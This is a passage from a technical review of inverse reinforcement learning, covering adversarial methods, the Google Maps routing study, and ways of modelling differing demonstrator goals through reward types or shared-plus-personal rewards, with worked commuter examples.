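For hurried travellers, if the policy starts by taking each route half the time, the best discriminator outputs 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.5) = 0.64 for route A and 0.19 for route B. The values of f are −0.13 and −2.13, which differ by 2, as do the true rewards of −5 and −7. In step 3, the policy's reward is 0.57 for taking A and −1.43 for taking B, so it shifts towards A. When it takes A 88% of the time, both rewards are zero and training stops. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every decision, but the values of f for the two routes still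 differ by 2.

An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), leaves π out of the discriminator's formula. Its discriminator also ends up outputting 0.5 everywhere, so no reward can be extracted from it.

### Separating the reward from the map

With a single choice, the advantage is as useful as the reward itself. On a longer journey, it also reflects where each action leads on the training map. A side street that leads to a quick bridge gets a high f, and keeps it after the bridge closes. To separate the two, Fu and colleagues write

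f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the reward of a state and h is a shaping term, which leaves behaviour unchanged because its contributions cancel along a route. If the environment has no chance in it and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting g = r and h = V reproduces it exactly. Fu and colleagues prove that training to the optimum recovers these two functions up to constants, provided that chains of states with a common predecessor link every pair of states.

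In randomly generated problems with 16 states, g recovered the true reward when it depended only on the state, and the advantage when it could also depend on the action. The state-only version also transferred better when the environment changed. But the restriction can make the fit worse. On the simulated running robot, it cut the score from 1,840 to 892. The state-only version also requires the state that followed each action, which *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) points out is unavailable in many settings with fixed records or partial observation.

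Critics often object that adversarial training is unstable. The discriminator's task changes whenever the policy improves, and the policy's reward changes whenever the discriminator does. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that the resulting reward may be unstable too. The proof that f recovers the advantage applies only at the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it.

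AIRL implementations also differ in their discriminators. In the Arctic study, the main version of AIRL uses an ordinary discriminator without π in its formula and takes the discriminator's raw score as the reward. At the optimum, that score is zero for every decision, as in GAIL. This may help explain why routes planned with this reward were 12 to 14 times too long, even though the model predicted next steps well. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also ran AIRL with the original formula.

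Adversarial training can also miss some of the variety among demonstrators. Suppose half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Policies for continuous movement often describe a single typical path with some spread around it. In *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021) explain that adversarial training with such a policy settles on one side. They used policies that mix several paths, and built the reward by adding up a series of discriminators. In a toy path-planning task, a new policy trained on this reward found good paths that the original training had missed. A new policy trained on the reward from an adapted version of AIRL mostly repeated paths that training had already found.

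This objection is weaker for road networks, where the policy assigns a probability to each turn, so one shared reward can be consistent with half the travellers turning left and half turning right.

### The Google Maps study

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* appeared in 2023 and was revised in 2024. It describes itself as the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. Its road network has about 200 million states, and each state is a road segment. The researchers trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million, all from a two-week period. The average car trip covered 9.7 km and about 100 segments.

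At this scale, learning a reward has a practical advantage over learning a policy. A table of the best turns for every destination grows with the square of the number of segments, while a table of rewards holds one number for each permitted turn. Google can compute the rewards in advance and run a fast route search when someone asks for directions.

Training is expensive, however, because soft value iteration has to spread values across a large map for each trip. Barnes and colleagues reduced the cost with an algorithm called receding horizon inverse planning:

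1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast search for the best path, to compute the value of every segment under the current reward.
2. Starting from these values, run H steps of soft value iteration.
3. Starting from points along the real trip, predict where travellers would go if they followed the soft policy for H steps and the best path after that.
4. Use the differences between these predictions and the real trip to update the reward.

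This is the maximum-entropy method when H is unlimited, and it uses the Q* formula from Bayesian IRL when H = 1. The best results came from H = 10, which also trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many paths nearby and approximate farther away. But accuracy was only 0.23 percentage points higher than with maximum entropy (p = 0.051), which is weak evidence for a theory of how people plan.

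The short horizon also avoids a failure of the maximum-entropy method, whose loss jumped when rewards came close to zero. If every junction offers two onward roads, the number of possible routes doubles with each segment. Z is then infinite unless each segment's reward is below −log 2 ≈ −0.69, because the many long routes outweigh the few short ones. Barnes and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the set of weights that keep Z finite is convex. They have no such result for neural networks, and kept their maximum-entropy training stable by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

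For the worldwide model, the researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward, or expert, on the trips in each one. Experts did worse outside their own regions, which Barnes and colleagues attribute to local preferences. Barnes (2023) also writes in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that preferences vary with local geography. But differences in road data quality could also cause this drop. Within a region, every driver has the same reward, and the researchers leave personal rewards to future work.

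Worldwide, the share of car trips that the model predicted exactly rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%. The researchers compared different kinds of reward in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Cologne and Manila. The table shows their results for car trips. The learned rewards all used the receding-horizon algorithm, and the parameter counts are for the whole world.

| Reward | Parameters | Exact match | Overlap | Negative log-likelihood |
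|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | none learned | 40.34% | 0.657 | not reported |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | none learned | 42.74% | 0.682 | not reported |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.52% | 0.697 | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.26% | 0.696 | 3.59 |
| Sparse linear | 360 million | 49.26% | 0.710 | 26.75 |
| Network plus sparse linear | 360 million | 50.30% | 0.709 | 2.88 |

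Replacing the linear reward with a network raised exact matches by only 0.74 points and slightly lowered the overlap. With about 360,000 test trips, the gain in exact matches is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small given that the network has 37 times as many parameters and engineers can no longer interpret the reward weight by weight.

However, the comparison is not a strong test of shared networks. The networks each had just two hidden layers of 18 units. Their inputs were predicted travel times and fixed properties of roads, such as distance, surface and speed limit. The study lists no inputs for the weather or the purpose of the trip, so the networks had few changing circumstances to combine.

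The sparse linear reward gained far more, 3.74 points over the ordinary linear reward. It has a separate parameter for every edge of the road graph (a permitted move from one segment to the next), not a few weights on shared features as its name suggests. These parameters in effect act as local corrections, and a penalty on their absolute size keeps most of them at or near zero.

### Why accuracy and likelihood disagree

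The sparse reward predicted more routes exactly than the network did, but its negative log-likelihood was more than seven times as high. An exact match depends only on which route has the highest reward, whereas the likelihood also depends on how much higher that reward is than the others. If a modeller multiplies both of a hurried traveller's weights by ten, route A still has the higher reward, and predicting it is still right 88% of the time. But the gap between the two rewards grows from 2 to 20, so the model gives route B a probability of about two in a billion. The traveller takes B on 12% of days, so the average negative log-likelihood rises from 0.37 to 2.38.

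Barnes and colleagues do not explain the disagreement, but the most likely cause is a problem of scale like this one. All their models started from the hand-tuned penalties, which can rank routes well without giving sensible probabilities. Changing a few weights in a linear reward or a network can shrink every reward on the map. Rescaling the sparse reward would require changing millions of corrections at once, despite a penalty on their size, so it probably kept the overconfident scale it started with. Adding a network makes rescaling easy again, which fits the score's fall from 26.75 to 2.88 while exact matches rose by only about one point. The choice of algorithm can't be the reason, because the sparse reward scored between 26.7 and 26.9 with all three algorithms for which the study reports a likelihood.

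### What a correction can say about a new road

The largest corrections often reveal errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, but drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. In Spokane, it learned a large negative reward for a road that the map wrongly showed as drivable. These corrections improve directions and help engineers find faulty data, but they don't show what drivers want.

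The corrections also do not transfer to other places. A road that opens next year has no trained correction, so its reward must come from the linear part or the network. If an existing road has no recorded trips but the model predicts some, training lowers the road's reward, whether drivers dislike it or it was closed for those two weeks. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the sparse reward cannot be trained in one region and used worldwide, because each parameter belongs to a single edge.

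The tests could not expose this weakness because the training and test trips, split by date within the same two weeks, used the same road network. Much of the 3.74-point gain may come from memorising particular places. The comparison between the linear reward and the network is more relevant to predicting how drivers would use a new bridge. The network's advantage in that comparison was 0.74 points, also measured on existing roads.

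## Sorting demonstrators, or moments, into a few reward types

A shared reward can match a mixed population's past behaviour exactly and still predict its future behaviour badly. Suppose half of a town's commuters are hurried and half are thrifty, and no recorded feature distinguishes them. At a $4 toll, 88% of hurried trips and 12% of thrifty trips take route A, for an average of 50%. At a $1 toll, the figures are 94% and 65%, for an average of 80%. A shared reward with weights w_t = 0.121 and w_c = 0.453 reproduces both averages. If the toll rises to $8, this reward predicts that 14% of trips will take route A, but the true figure is 37%.

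The single reward implies that commuters would pay $16 to save an hour, but no real commuter values time at that rate. An $8 toll to save 15 minutes comes to $32 an hour, so the single reward predicts that most commuters will avoid route A. Hurried commuters would pay up to $48 an hour, and 73% of them stay on route A, while almost no thrifty ones do. Two reward functions, one for each type, predict route choices correctly at every toll.

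But if a researcher has only one trip from each person at these two tolls, one reward explains the data as well as two. Repeated trips by the same people can reveal the two types. If everyone had the single reward, one commuter in eight would choose the same route on all four trips at the $4 toll, whereas 60% do in the mixed town.

### Finding the types and their rewards together

If a researcher knew everyone's type, fitting a reward to each type would be an ordinary IRL problem. If the researcher knew the rewards, working out the types would be easy too. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between these two problems. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, applied it to IRL. The researcher chooses the number of types, gives each type j random starting weights and a starting share ρ_j of the population, and then repeats three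 steps:

1. Compute the probability z_ij that person i belongs to type j.
2. Set each share ρ_j to the average of z_ij over all people.
3. Refit each type's reward to everyone's data, counting person i's data with the weight z_ij.

The first step uses Bayes' rule:

z_ij = ρ_j Π π_j(a | s) / Σ_k ρ_k Π π_k(a | s),

where π_j is the policy for type j's current reward and each product runs over the person's recorded decisions.

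Suppose a commuter takes route A on three of four trips at the $4 toll. The probability of this record is about 0.88³ × 0.12 = 0.08 for a hurried commuter and about 0.12³ × 0.88 = 0.0015 for a thrifty one. If the two types are equally common, she is 98% likely to be hurried. In the third step, her three trips on route A count as 2.95 trips for the hurried reward and 0.05 for the thrifty one.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues sorted single trajectories rather than people, so the same driver could be classed as careful on a trip to the shops and rushed on the way to a meeting. Sorting people only requires multiplying the likelihoods of all of a person's trips under each reward type.

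The same formula gives the probability that a newcomer belongs to each type. After one trip on route A at the $4 toll, a new commuter is 88% likely to be hurried. To plan on a newcomer's behalf, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average the types' rewards, weighted by these probabilities, much as Bayesian IRL averages its samples. Averaging the types' forecasts is better for predicting what the newcomer will do. At an $8 toll, the averaged forecast gives route A a probability of 64%, while the soft-optimal policy for the averaged reward gives it 56%.

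Each round of EM improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the result depends on the initial guess. Suppose half the commuters took route A on all four trips and the other half never did. If the initial guess is that one type takes route A 60% of the time and the other takes it 40% of the time, the first round puts the regular users of route A in the first type with 84% probability, and the second raises this to 99.8%. But if both types start with identical weights, everyone belongs equally to both, so both refits give the same pooled reward and the types never separate.

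Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, found that EM can also settle on types that predict well but have poor rewards. They therefore group trajectories with similar feature totals and fit a reward to each group before running EM. On a simulated benchmark, this produced much better groups than random starts, and EM needed very few rounds. They also prove that, if the groups are far enough apart in their features, a further round of EM will barely change the memberships. This doesn't guarantee that the groups are correct, because EM can also converge to a wrong answer.

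### Letting the number of types grow

EM needs the number of types in advance. Fit to the training data can't determine this number, because an extra type can always copy an existing one, so adding types never makes the best fit worse. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) addressed this by adding to Bayesian IRL a Dirichlet process, a prior over groupings that always leaves some probability for a new group.

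The prior assigns people to types one at a time. If n people already have types, the next person joins a type with m members with probability m/(n + α) and starts a new type with probability α/(n + α), where α is a number the researcher chooses. Multiplying each prior probability by the probability of the person's behaviour under that type gives the relative probability of each assignment. A sampler repeatedly reassigns people and adjusts the rewards.

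Suppose α is 1, and a model has already sorted ten commuters into hurried and thrifty types. An eleventh takes route A on two of four trips when the toll is $4, which is unusual for either type. If every rate of using route A is equally likely for a new type, there is a 23% chance that she is the first of a new type. If she instead takes route A on ten of 20 trips, the chance is over 99%. The model therefore adds a type when there is enough evidence for one.

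The researcher's choice of α still influences how many types the method finds. With α = 1, the expected number of types under the prior is about five for 100 people and about seven for 1,000. Sampling is also slow, as in Bayesian IRL.

### Students who choose how to learn

Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, tested whether sorting people into types improves predictions about real students. The students learned probability with tutoring software. They could solve a problem alone, study a worked solution, or share the work with the software. Islam kept the 53 of 128 students who had moved to a higher performance group between the first and last tests or stayed in the top one. The model used 142 features of each student's progress and behaviour.

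EM found four groups of 25, 13, 11 and 4 students. In cross-validation, the method was 79.5% accurate with groups and 73.7% accurate with a single group. In a harder test, Islam trained the models on 24 students from spring 2021 and predicted the choices of 29 students from spring 2022. Accuracy was 74.5% with groups and 66.9% without.

This is good evidence that students differ in ways that a single policy doesn't capture, but weaker evidence that they have different goals. The method learns a policy for each group, not a reward function, so the groups could differ in habits or in what they find difficult. The four groups also did not differ significantly in test scores, learning gains or training time. Islam suggests this may be because all 53 students had done well.

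The number of groups was also unstable. Islam chose it with a rule of thumb, stopping when a group was empty or the fit hardly changed. The rule gave four groups for all 53 students, but five for the 24 students from 2021.

In hospital records on preventing septic shock, the model with multiple groups did better than the single-group version on all four measures in the largest of three datasets. In each of the two smaller datasets, it did better on two measures and worse on the other two. Islam attributes the mixed results to less variety in the smaller datasets. But extra groups are also harder to estimate from small datasets, so the results don't show how much variety those datasets contained.

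### Goals that change along the way

A commuter might prioritise speed until she is sure of arriving on time, then prioritise saving money. Assigning a single reward type to each person or trip can't represent this change. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) describes three earlier methods that let the reward change during a trajectory, all developed for studying animals.

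Dynamic IRL, from 2022, models the reward as a weighted combination of several goal maps, with weights that change smoothly over time. This suits gradual changes such as growing tiredness, but requires solving a separate planning problem for every time step. Multi-intention inverse Q-learning, from 2024, assumes the demonstrator switches between a few fixed rewards. The chance of switching depends only on the current reward, so an animal that has just started looking for water is as likely to stop as one that has been looking for an hour. SWIRL, from 2025, lets the chance of switching depend on the animal's location and the rewards depend on recent history. But the number of states grows quickly with the length of that history. In a maze with 127 places, keeping track of the last two places visited requires 127² = 16,129 states.

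Sheng and colleagues' own method, PRISM, uses a recurrent neural network to summarise the history. At each step i, the network outputs a probability f_ik for each type k. PRISM then repeats three steps:

1. Multiply f_ik by the probability that type k's policy gives to the recorded action, and rescale the results to add up to one. This gives the probability that the demonstrator was following type k at that step.
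2. Train the network so that its outputs move towards these probabilities.
3. Refit each type's reward, counting each recorded step in proportion to its probability of belonging to that type.

This method also uses the EM algorithm, but it sorts moments instead of people into reward types. The network can learn how much of the past matters, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the number of past steps in advance.

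The first test used a simulated agent on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent heads for one corner, and each time it meets a barrier, a hidden counter goes up by one. The agent then switches to the opposite corner with a probability of 15% times the count, up to 90%. A model in which switching depends only on the current type can't represent the counter. PRISM predicted held-out moves best, followed closely by inverse Q-learning.

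The recovered rewards were less convincing. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error in the value of states under both goals, but this doesn't match their own figures. When the agent had given up, PRISM's error was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for inverse Q-learning and 6.74 for a single reward. When the agent was still heading for its original corner, the single reward had a lower error than PRISM, 2.06 compared with 2.40.

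The second test used records of ten thirsty mice exploring a dark maze for seven hours. One end point supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. With three reward types, PRISM's log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65 nats per decision and SWIRL's was −0.73, so PRISM gave the mice's actual moves about 8% more probability. One type led the mice to the water and another led them back to the entrance. The third, which Sheng and colleagues call exploration, had no clear destination.

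The third test is closer to human goals, since people steered the robot arms by remote control. The researchers sorted camera images into 2,048 states and arm movements into 32 actions. Given four reward types and no phase labels, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that the researchers could recognise as approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. The boundaries between phases were consistent across different objects and surroundings.

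The held-out scores, which the table shows in nats per decision, don't single out one number of reward types as the natural choice for the mice or the robot arms.

| Number of types | Mice | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three reward types for the mice, partly because the maze had two obvious goals and the SWIRL study had also used three. They reported four for the robot arms because adding more produced segments too short to name. These choices are reasonable if the aim is a readable description, but they depend on the researchers' judgement about what looks like a goal.

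The scores may also overstate the benefit of extra types. In these experiments, the network's input at each step includes the action the demonstrator took at that step. If the held-out score uses the network's output, the forecast is based partly on the action it is meant to predict. For example, suppose a commuter tosses a coin every morning to choose between routes A and B. A model with one type that nearly always takes route A and another that nearly always takes route B could choose between them after seeing the route. It would score close to zero, although no forecast made before the toss can beat −0.69 in the long run.

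With this kind of leak, adding types would raise the score even if the demonstrator had only one goal. Penalties on rapid switching limited the problem in the mouse experiment, but the other two experiments had none. Repeating the tests with only past actions as inputs would show how much of the gain remains.

Islam's results could have a similar problem, because the formula that assigns a student to a group uses that student's own choices. A fair test has to assign new students to groups using their early choices, then predict their later ones.

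PRISM also depends on training to find separate types. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a transformer and kept three types, the score on the mice was −0.87, the same as with one type. Most likely, the types never separated, as in the commuter example when both types start with the same weights.

### Grouping behaviour before fitting rewards

All of these methods that fit rewards by EM sort behaviour by asking which reward would best explain it. A bad reward can therefore produce bad groups, which then make the next reward worse. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose grouping similar behaviour first and fitting rewards afterwards. Their method, CoMI-IRL, has three stages:

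1. A transformer turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. Training pulls together two slightly different encodings of the same trajectory, along with encodings of its parts, and pushes different trajectories apart.
2. An algorithm links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and looks for closely linked groups. The number of groups comes from the pattern of links.
3. An ordinary IRL method, such as AIRL, learns a separate reward for each group.

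CoMI-IRL fixes its groups of trajectories before reward learning begins, so a researcher can inspect them first and more easily find out which stage failed. Snoswell and colleagues also begin by grouping trajectories, but they let EM change the groups afterwards.

Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots. For each robot, they trained policies for three or six tasks, such as running forwards, running backwards and balancing, and recorded 100 trajectories from each policy. They compared CoMI-IRL with k-means, a standard clustering method, which they applied to the original trajectories, and with Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns groups and rewards together and needs the number of groups and a few labelled examples. They gave both k-means and Ess-InfoGAIL the correct number of groups. The table shows how well the groups matched the true tasks, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for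 no relationship.

| Robot | True tasks | K-means | Ess-InfoGAIL | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

CoMI-IRL did at least as well as the other methods on every robot without being given the number of tasks. A wrong number can lower performance. On Hopper, Ess-InfoGAIL's score fell from 1.00 with three groups to 0.42 with twelve. But k-means also sorted Pusher and Hopper perfectly, so only the other three robots show a benefit from the transformer. All the demonstrators were trained policies with clearly different tasks, and Mone and colleagues acknowledge that differences in real data may be more subtle.

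The main weakness of grouping by behaviour is that it can split demonstrations that share the same reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found 12 groups, two for each target, because it also separated trajectories by which way the elbow bent. The true reward depends only on the fingertip, so both groups for a target had the same goal. Mone and colleagues see the split as an advantage because an engineer can then choose an elbow position.

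The split also affected the rewards. On a scale from 0, a perfect match with the true reward, to 1, the worst, the separate rewards from Mone and colleagues' method averaged 0.71. Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups did better, at 0.62. When the researchers combined the two rewards for each target by taking the higher value, their method's score improved to 0.54. Doing this with human data would require already knowing which groups shared a goal, which is what people would use the method to learn.

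### Types that reflect circumstances

Similar behaviour can also come from different goals. A method that groups by behaviour could easily put a hurried commuter held up by roadworks together with a thrifty one on a clear road, since both take route A 12% of the time. Sorting by reward with EM would eventually separate them if the data included the longer travel time, because a thrifty commuter facing the same roadworks would take route A only 2% of the time.

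But when the data omit a relevant circumstance, both kinds of method can produce a type that reflects that circumstance. Snoswell and colleagues applied theirs to taxi journeys in Porto and found distinct driving styles. They give the example of drivers taking different routes between the same places because one passenger wants the cheapest trip and another wants the fastest. A type found in such journeys may reflect the passenger's preferences rather than the driver's.

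The experiments on switching have the same ambiguity. A mouse that has just drunk can't get more water for 90 seconds, so it has reason to go elsewhere even if its preferences never change. A single reward that takes the time since the last drink as an input might explain both the trips to the water and the trips away from it. The barrier counter could be a similar input in the grid experiment. Recorded circumstances may not be able to replace hidden types in general, but a comparison between types and a single reward is fair only if both get the same information.

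The robot phases are an even clearer case. Someone who wants a cup on a shelf has to approach it, grasp it and carry it, so a single reward for having the cup there could produce all three phases. PRISM's segments could still help an engineer teach or describe the task, but they may be steps of one plan. A model that gives each step its own reward could fail when the steps have to happen in a different order.

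Types can also describe people poorly even when their goals differ. If commuters' willingness to pay is spread evenly from $7 to $48 an hour, the town has no natural number of types. A model with two types would treat someone at $25 as an uncertain mixture of hurried and thrifty, and larger datasets would keep justifying more types.

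## Individual rewards built from a shared part and a personal part

A commuter who would pay $25 to save an hour is neither hurried nor thrifty, but one extra number is enough to describe her. Let u be 1 for hurried commuters, −1 for thrifty ones and something in between for most other people, and set

w_t = 0.15 + 0.05u and w_c = 0.5625 − 0.3125u.

The commuter at $25 has u = 0.47. Each person has their own u, but the four constants are the same for everyone, so a model can learn them from the whole town's trips.

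The case for individual rewards depends on splitting them into a shared part and a personal part. People share most of what they want, and their differences may follow a few common patterns. If so, a model can learn the shared part from thousands of people and needs only a little data from each new person. In the commuting example, 40 trips at two tolls left a standard error of 0.21 on a hurried commuter's weight on dollars. If the four constants are already known and the model only has to estimate u, the same 40 trips reduce the error to 0.04. Without the shared part, reaching that error would take more than 900 trips.

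Learning only one number per person saves data, but it works only if people differ in the way the model assumes. Suppose a commuter has hurried tastes but chooses much less regularly, so both her weights are a tenth of the usual size. She takes route A on 55% of days when the toll is $4. Setting u to 0.1 matches this figure, but predicts that she would take route A on 13% of days at an $8 toll, when she would actually take it on 52%. A second personal number, for regularity, would fix this, but the model would then need more data from everyone.

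### A prior learned from the population

A hierarchical prior treats each person's u as a draw from a distribution whose shape is also unknown:

u_i ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The model estimates the average μ and the spread σ from everyone's behaviour, so the data help determine how much it pools information across people. If the estimated σ is close to zero, everyone gets nearly the same reward, and if it is very large, the model in effect fits each person separately. In a town where σ is 0.5, the estimate for a hurried newcomer starts at μ. After four trips, split between the two tolls, it has moved about half of the way to the value estimated from her trips alone, and after 40 trips, 93% of the way.

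Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, brought this idea to IRL. They put the prior on the reward of every state, not on weights for features. Their model assumes that behaviour arises in three steps:

1. Draw a population, meaning a distribution over reward functions and over how reliably people choose.
2. Draw a reward function and a reliability c for each demonstrator from that population.
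3. Let each demonstrator choose actions with probability proportional to exp(c Q*(s, a)), as in Bayesian IRL.

The simplest fitting method draws many candidate populations and weights each by the probability it gives to all the recorded behaviour. The rewards of all states must add up to one, so a demonstrator who chooses more consistently gets a higher c rather than larger rewards.

On randomly generated problems, with one 50-step demonstration for each of 20 tasks, the hierarchical model led to better policies than a Bayesian model that assigned a single reward function to all the demonstrations. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the single-reward model slowly got worse. But Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf had drawn the true rewards from the same kind of hierarchy that the model assumes. The method also assumes a fixed formula for how people choose, which they consider hard to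 justify. Their second version infers each demonstrator's policy, then infers which rewards would make that policy nearly optimal. With longer demonstrations, it was much more efficient than drawing candidate populations at random.

The same mathematics covers one person doing several tasks and several people doing the same task in different ways. Most later experiments use different tasks, which are easier to tell apart than different people doing the same task. A robot's route to the left corner is clearly different from its route to the right corner, whereas two commuters with quite different values of time may take the same road on most days.

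### One reward per cultural group

A researcher with little data on each person can learn one reward per group instead of one per person. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Culturally-attuned AI* with 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which each player controls a chef and scores points by delivering onion soup. The participant's chef had onions close to the stove, while the other chef had to walk much further to get them. Participants could pass onions across a counter, but this used up time in a 60-second round. They didn't know that the other chef was a computer program.

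In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues used deep maximum-entropy IRL to fit a separate reward to each group. The network had 18 inputs, such as the player's position and whether there was an onion on the counter, and one hidden layer of 200 units. Sharing had a higher value relative to cooking in the reward learned from Latino participants than in the one learned from White participants, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts.

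The researchers also used two of the learned values in a different game, in which an agent decides whether to give money to a poorer one. They treated "the other agent has an onion" as a case of "the other agent has the resource", which was worth 0.27 in the Latino reward and 0.08 in the White reward. The agent with the Latino reward donated more often. This follows almost directly from the two numbers, and no people played the donation game, so the result doesn't show that the two groups would differ there too.

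Sharing varied widely within each group. The standard deviations were 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants, both larger than the group averages. Since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, many people must have shared little or nothing while others shared a lot. The reported test statistic implies that group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing, so an agent that knew only someone's group would predict that person's sharing badly.

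The averages may also reflect other differences between the groups. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones, and Oliveira and colleagues suggest studying the influence of gender. The gap between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. In the second round, participants moved to the worse kitchen, and half of them met a chef who helped. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. A fixed reward per group cannot represent the effect of such recent experience. A hierarchical model could give each group its own average and still let individuals differ around it. This would show how much the group label helps once the model has data on how a person plays.

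### Adding a personal reward to a common one

With neural networks, the natural design is a sum of two rewards. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, write

R_i(s, a) = R_0(s, a) + α_i R̃_i(s, a),

where R_0 is the common reward, R̃_i is the reward for strategy i, and the researcher chooses α_i. Their method trains each sum R_i as an AIRL reward with its own policy, and adds a penalty on the size of R̃_i. Without the penalty, R_0 could be zero and each R̃_i could do all the work. The penalty makes it cheaper to put anything that the strategies have in common into R_0. The name comes from network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of others. In an early form of the method, the common network learned from finished strategy rewards, but Chen and colleagues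 expected this to be slow and trained both parts together.

They tested it first on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with 20 strategies such as leaning the pole to the left, and on a one-legged robot that either hopped or crawled. The common reward had a correlation with the true task reward of 0.998 for the pole and 0.943 for the robot, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for a single AIRL reward fitted to all the demonstrations. For the pole, the strategy rewards had an average correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for AIRL trained on each strategy separately, but the evidence for this improvement is weak (p = 0.043 in a one-sided test). The researchers had also created the strategies by adding a bonus for variety to the task reward, so the strategies already fitted the model's assumption that each reward is a sum of two parts.

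Ten students then taught a real robot arm to play table tennis by guiding it through push, slice and topspin strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. However, the researchers told the students which stroke to play and gave the algorithm the stroke labels. Each "personal" reward therefore belongs to a stroke, and all ten students share it. The experiment shows that the method works on human demonstrations, but doesn't test whether it can learn how people's goals differ.

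The penalty also affects what the common reward means. If the penalty grows with the square of the personal rewards and everyone counts equally, the common reward that minimises it is the average of everyone's rewards. With equal numbers of hurried and thrifty commuters, its weights are (0.15, 0.5625), which implies a value of time of $16 an hour. With three hurried commuters for every thrifty one, the weights are (0.175, 0.406) and the value is $26 an hour, even though nobody's tastes have changed. The common reward describes the mix of people in the data and may not match exactly what any of them wants.

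### GRID and the behaviour everyone has in common

Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026), in *Do as the Romans Do*, make the common part the main product. Pedestrians at a crossing have different destinations, but they all obey the signal, and a robot that learned only this shared habit would already know something useful. Their method, General Reward Inference and Disentanglement (GRID), writes person p's reward as

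R_p(s, a) = R_g(s, a) + R_s(s, a, ω_p),

where R_g is the general reward, R_s is the specific reward, and ω_p is a short list of numbers for that person. Training combines three losses:

- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the sum and the person's actual reward.
- The embedding loss requires another network to recover ω_p from the state, the action and the predicted reward, which ties the list to what distinguishes the person.
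- The emphasis loss is −exp(R_g) / (exp(R_g) + exp(R_s)), which pushes as much of the reward as possible into the general part.

The specific network is also deliberately small. In a test with three artificial rewards, cos x + x, cos x and cos x − x, its hidden layers had 4 units each, while the general network's had 1,024. GRID recovered the cosine as the general part and the straight lines as the specific parts. With equally large networks and no emphasis loss, the general reward became zero everywhere, and the specific reward reproduced each total by itself. With the emphasis loss restored but the specific network still large, part of the cosine ended up in the specific reward.

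All three versions can fit the same totals, so the data don't determine the split. The split comes from inductive bias, here the size of one network and an extra loss. The artificial example is unusually clear because the straight lines average to zero. If the three rewards had been cos x + x, cos x + 2x and cos x + 3x, it would be unclear whether the shared part should include x, 2x or no line.

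A harder test used a driving simulator with four lanes. Three simulated drivers each preferred a different lane, and all earned reward for going fast and avoiding crashes. A new driver trained only on GRID's general reward lasted 37.9 steps on average, compared with 33.0 for the original drivers, 31.7 for behavioural cloning and 30.4 for AIRL. The GRID driver spread its time almost evenly over the lanes, while the drivers trained with the other two methods favoured the middle of the three preferred lanes.

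Chang and colleagues then adapted each driver to prefer the fourth lane, which no demonstrator had preferred. During this extra training, the drivers got no reward for speed or safety, so they had to retain what they had already learned about both. The table also shows a driver trained from scratch with the full reward. The reward column counts only speed and safety.

| Starting point | Reward | Steps survived | Share of maximum time in the new lane |
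|---|---|---|---|
| GRID's general driver | 34.9 | 37.9 | 35% |
| Driver trained for a different lane | 34.0 | 34.9 | 30% |
| Behavioural cloning | 29.9 | 32.0 | 27% |
| AIRL | 24.3 | 26.0 | 19% |
| No earlier training | 22.1 | 23.7 | 23% |

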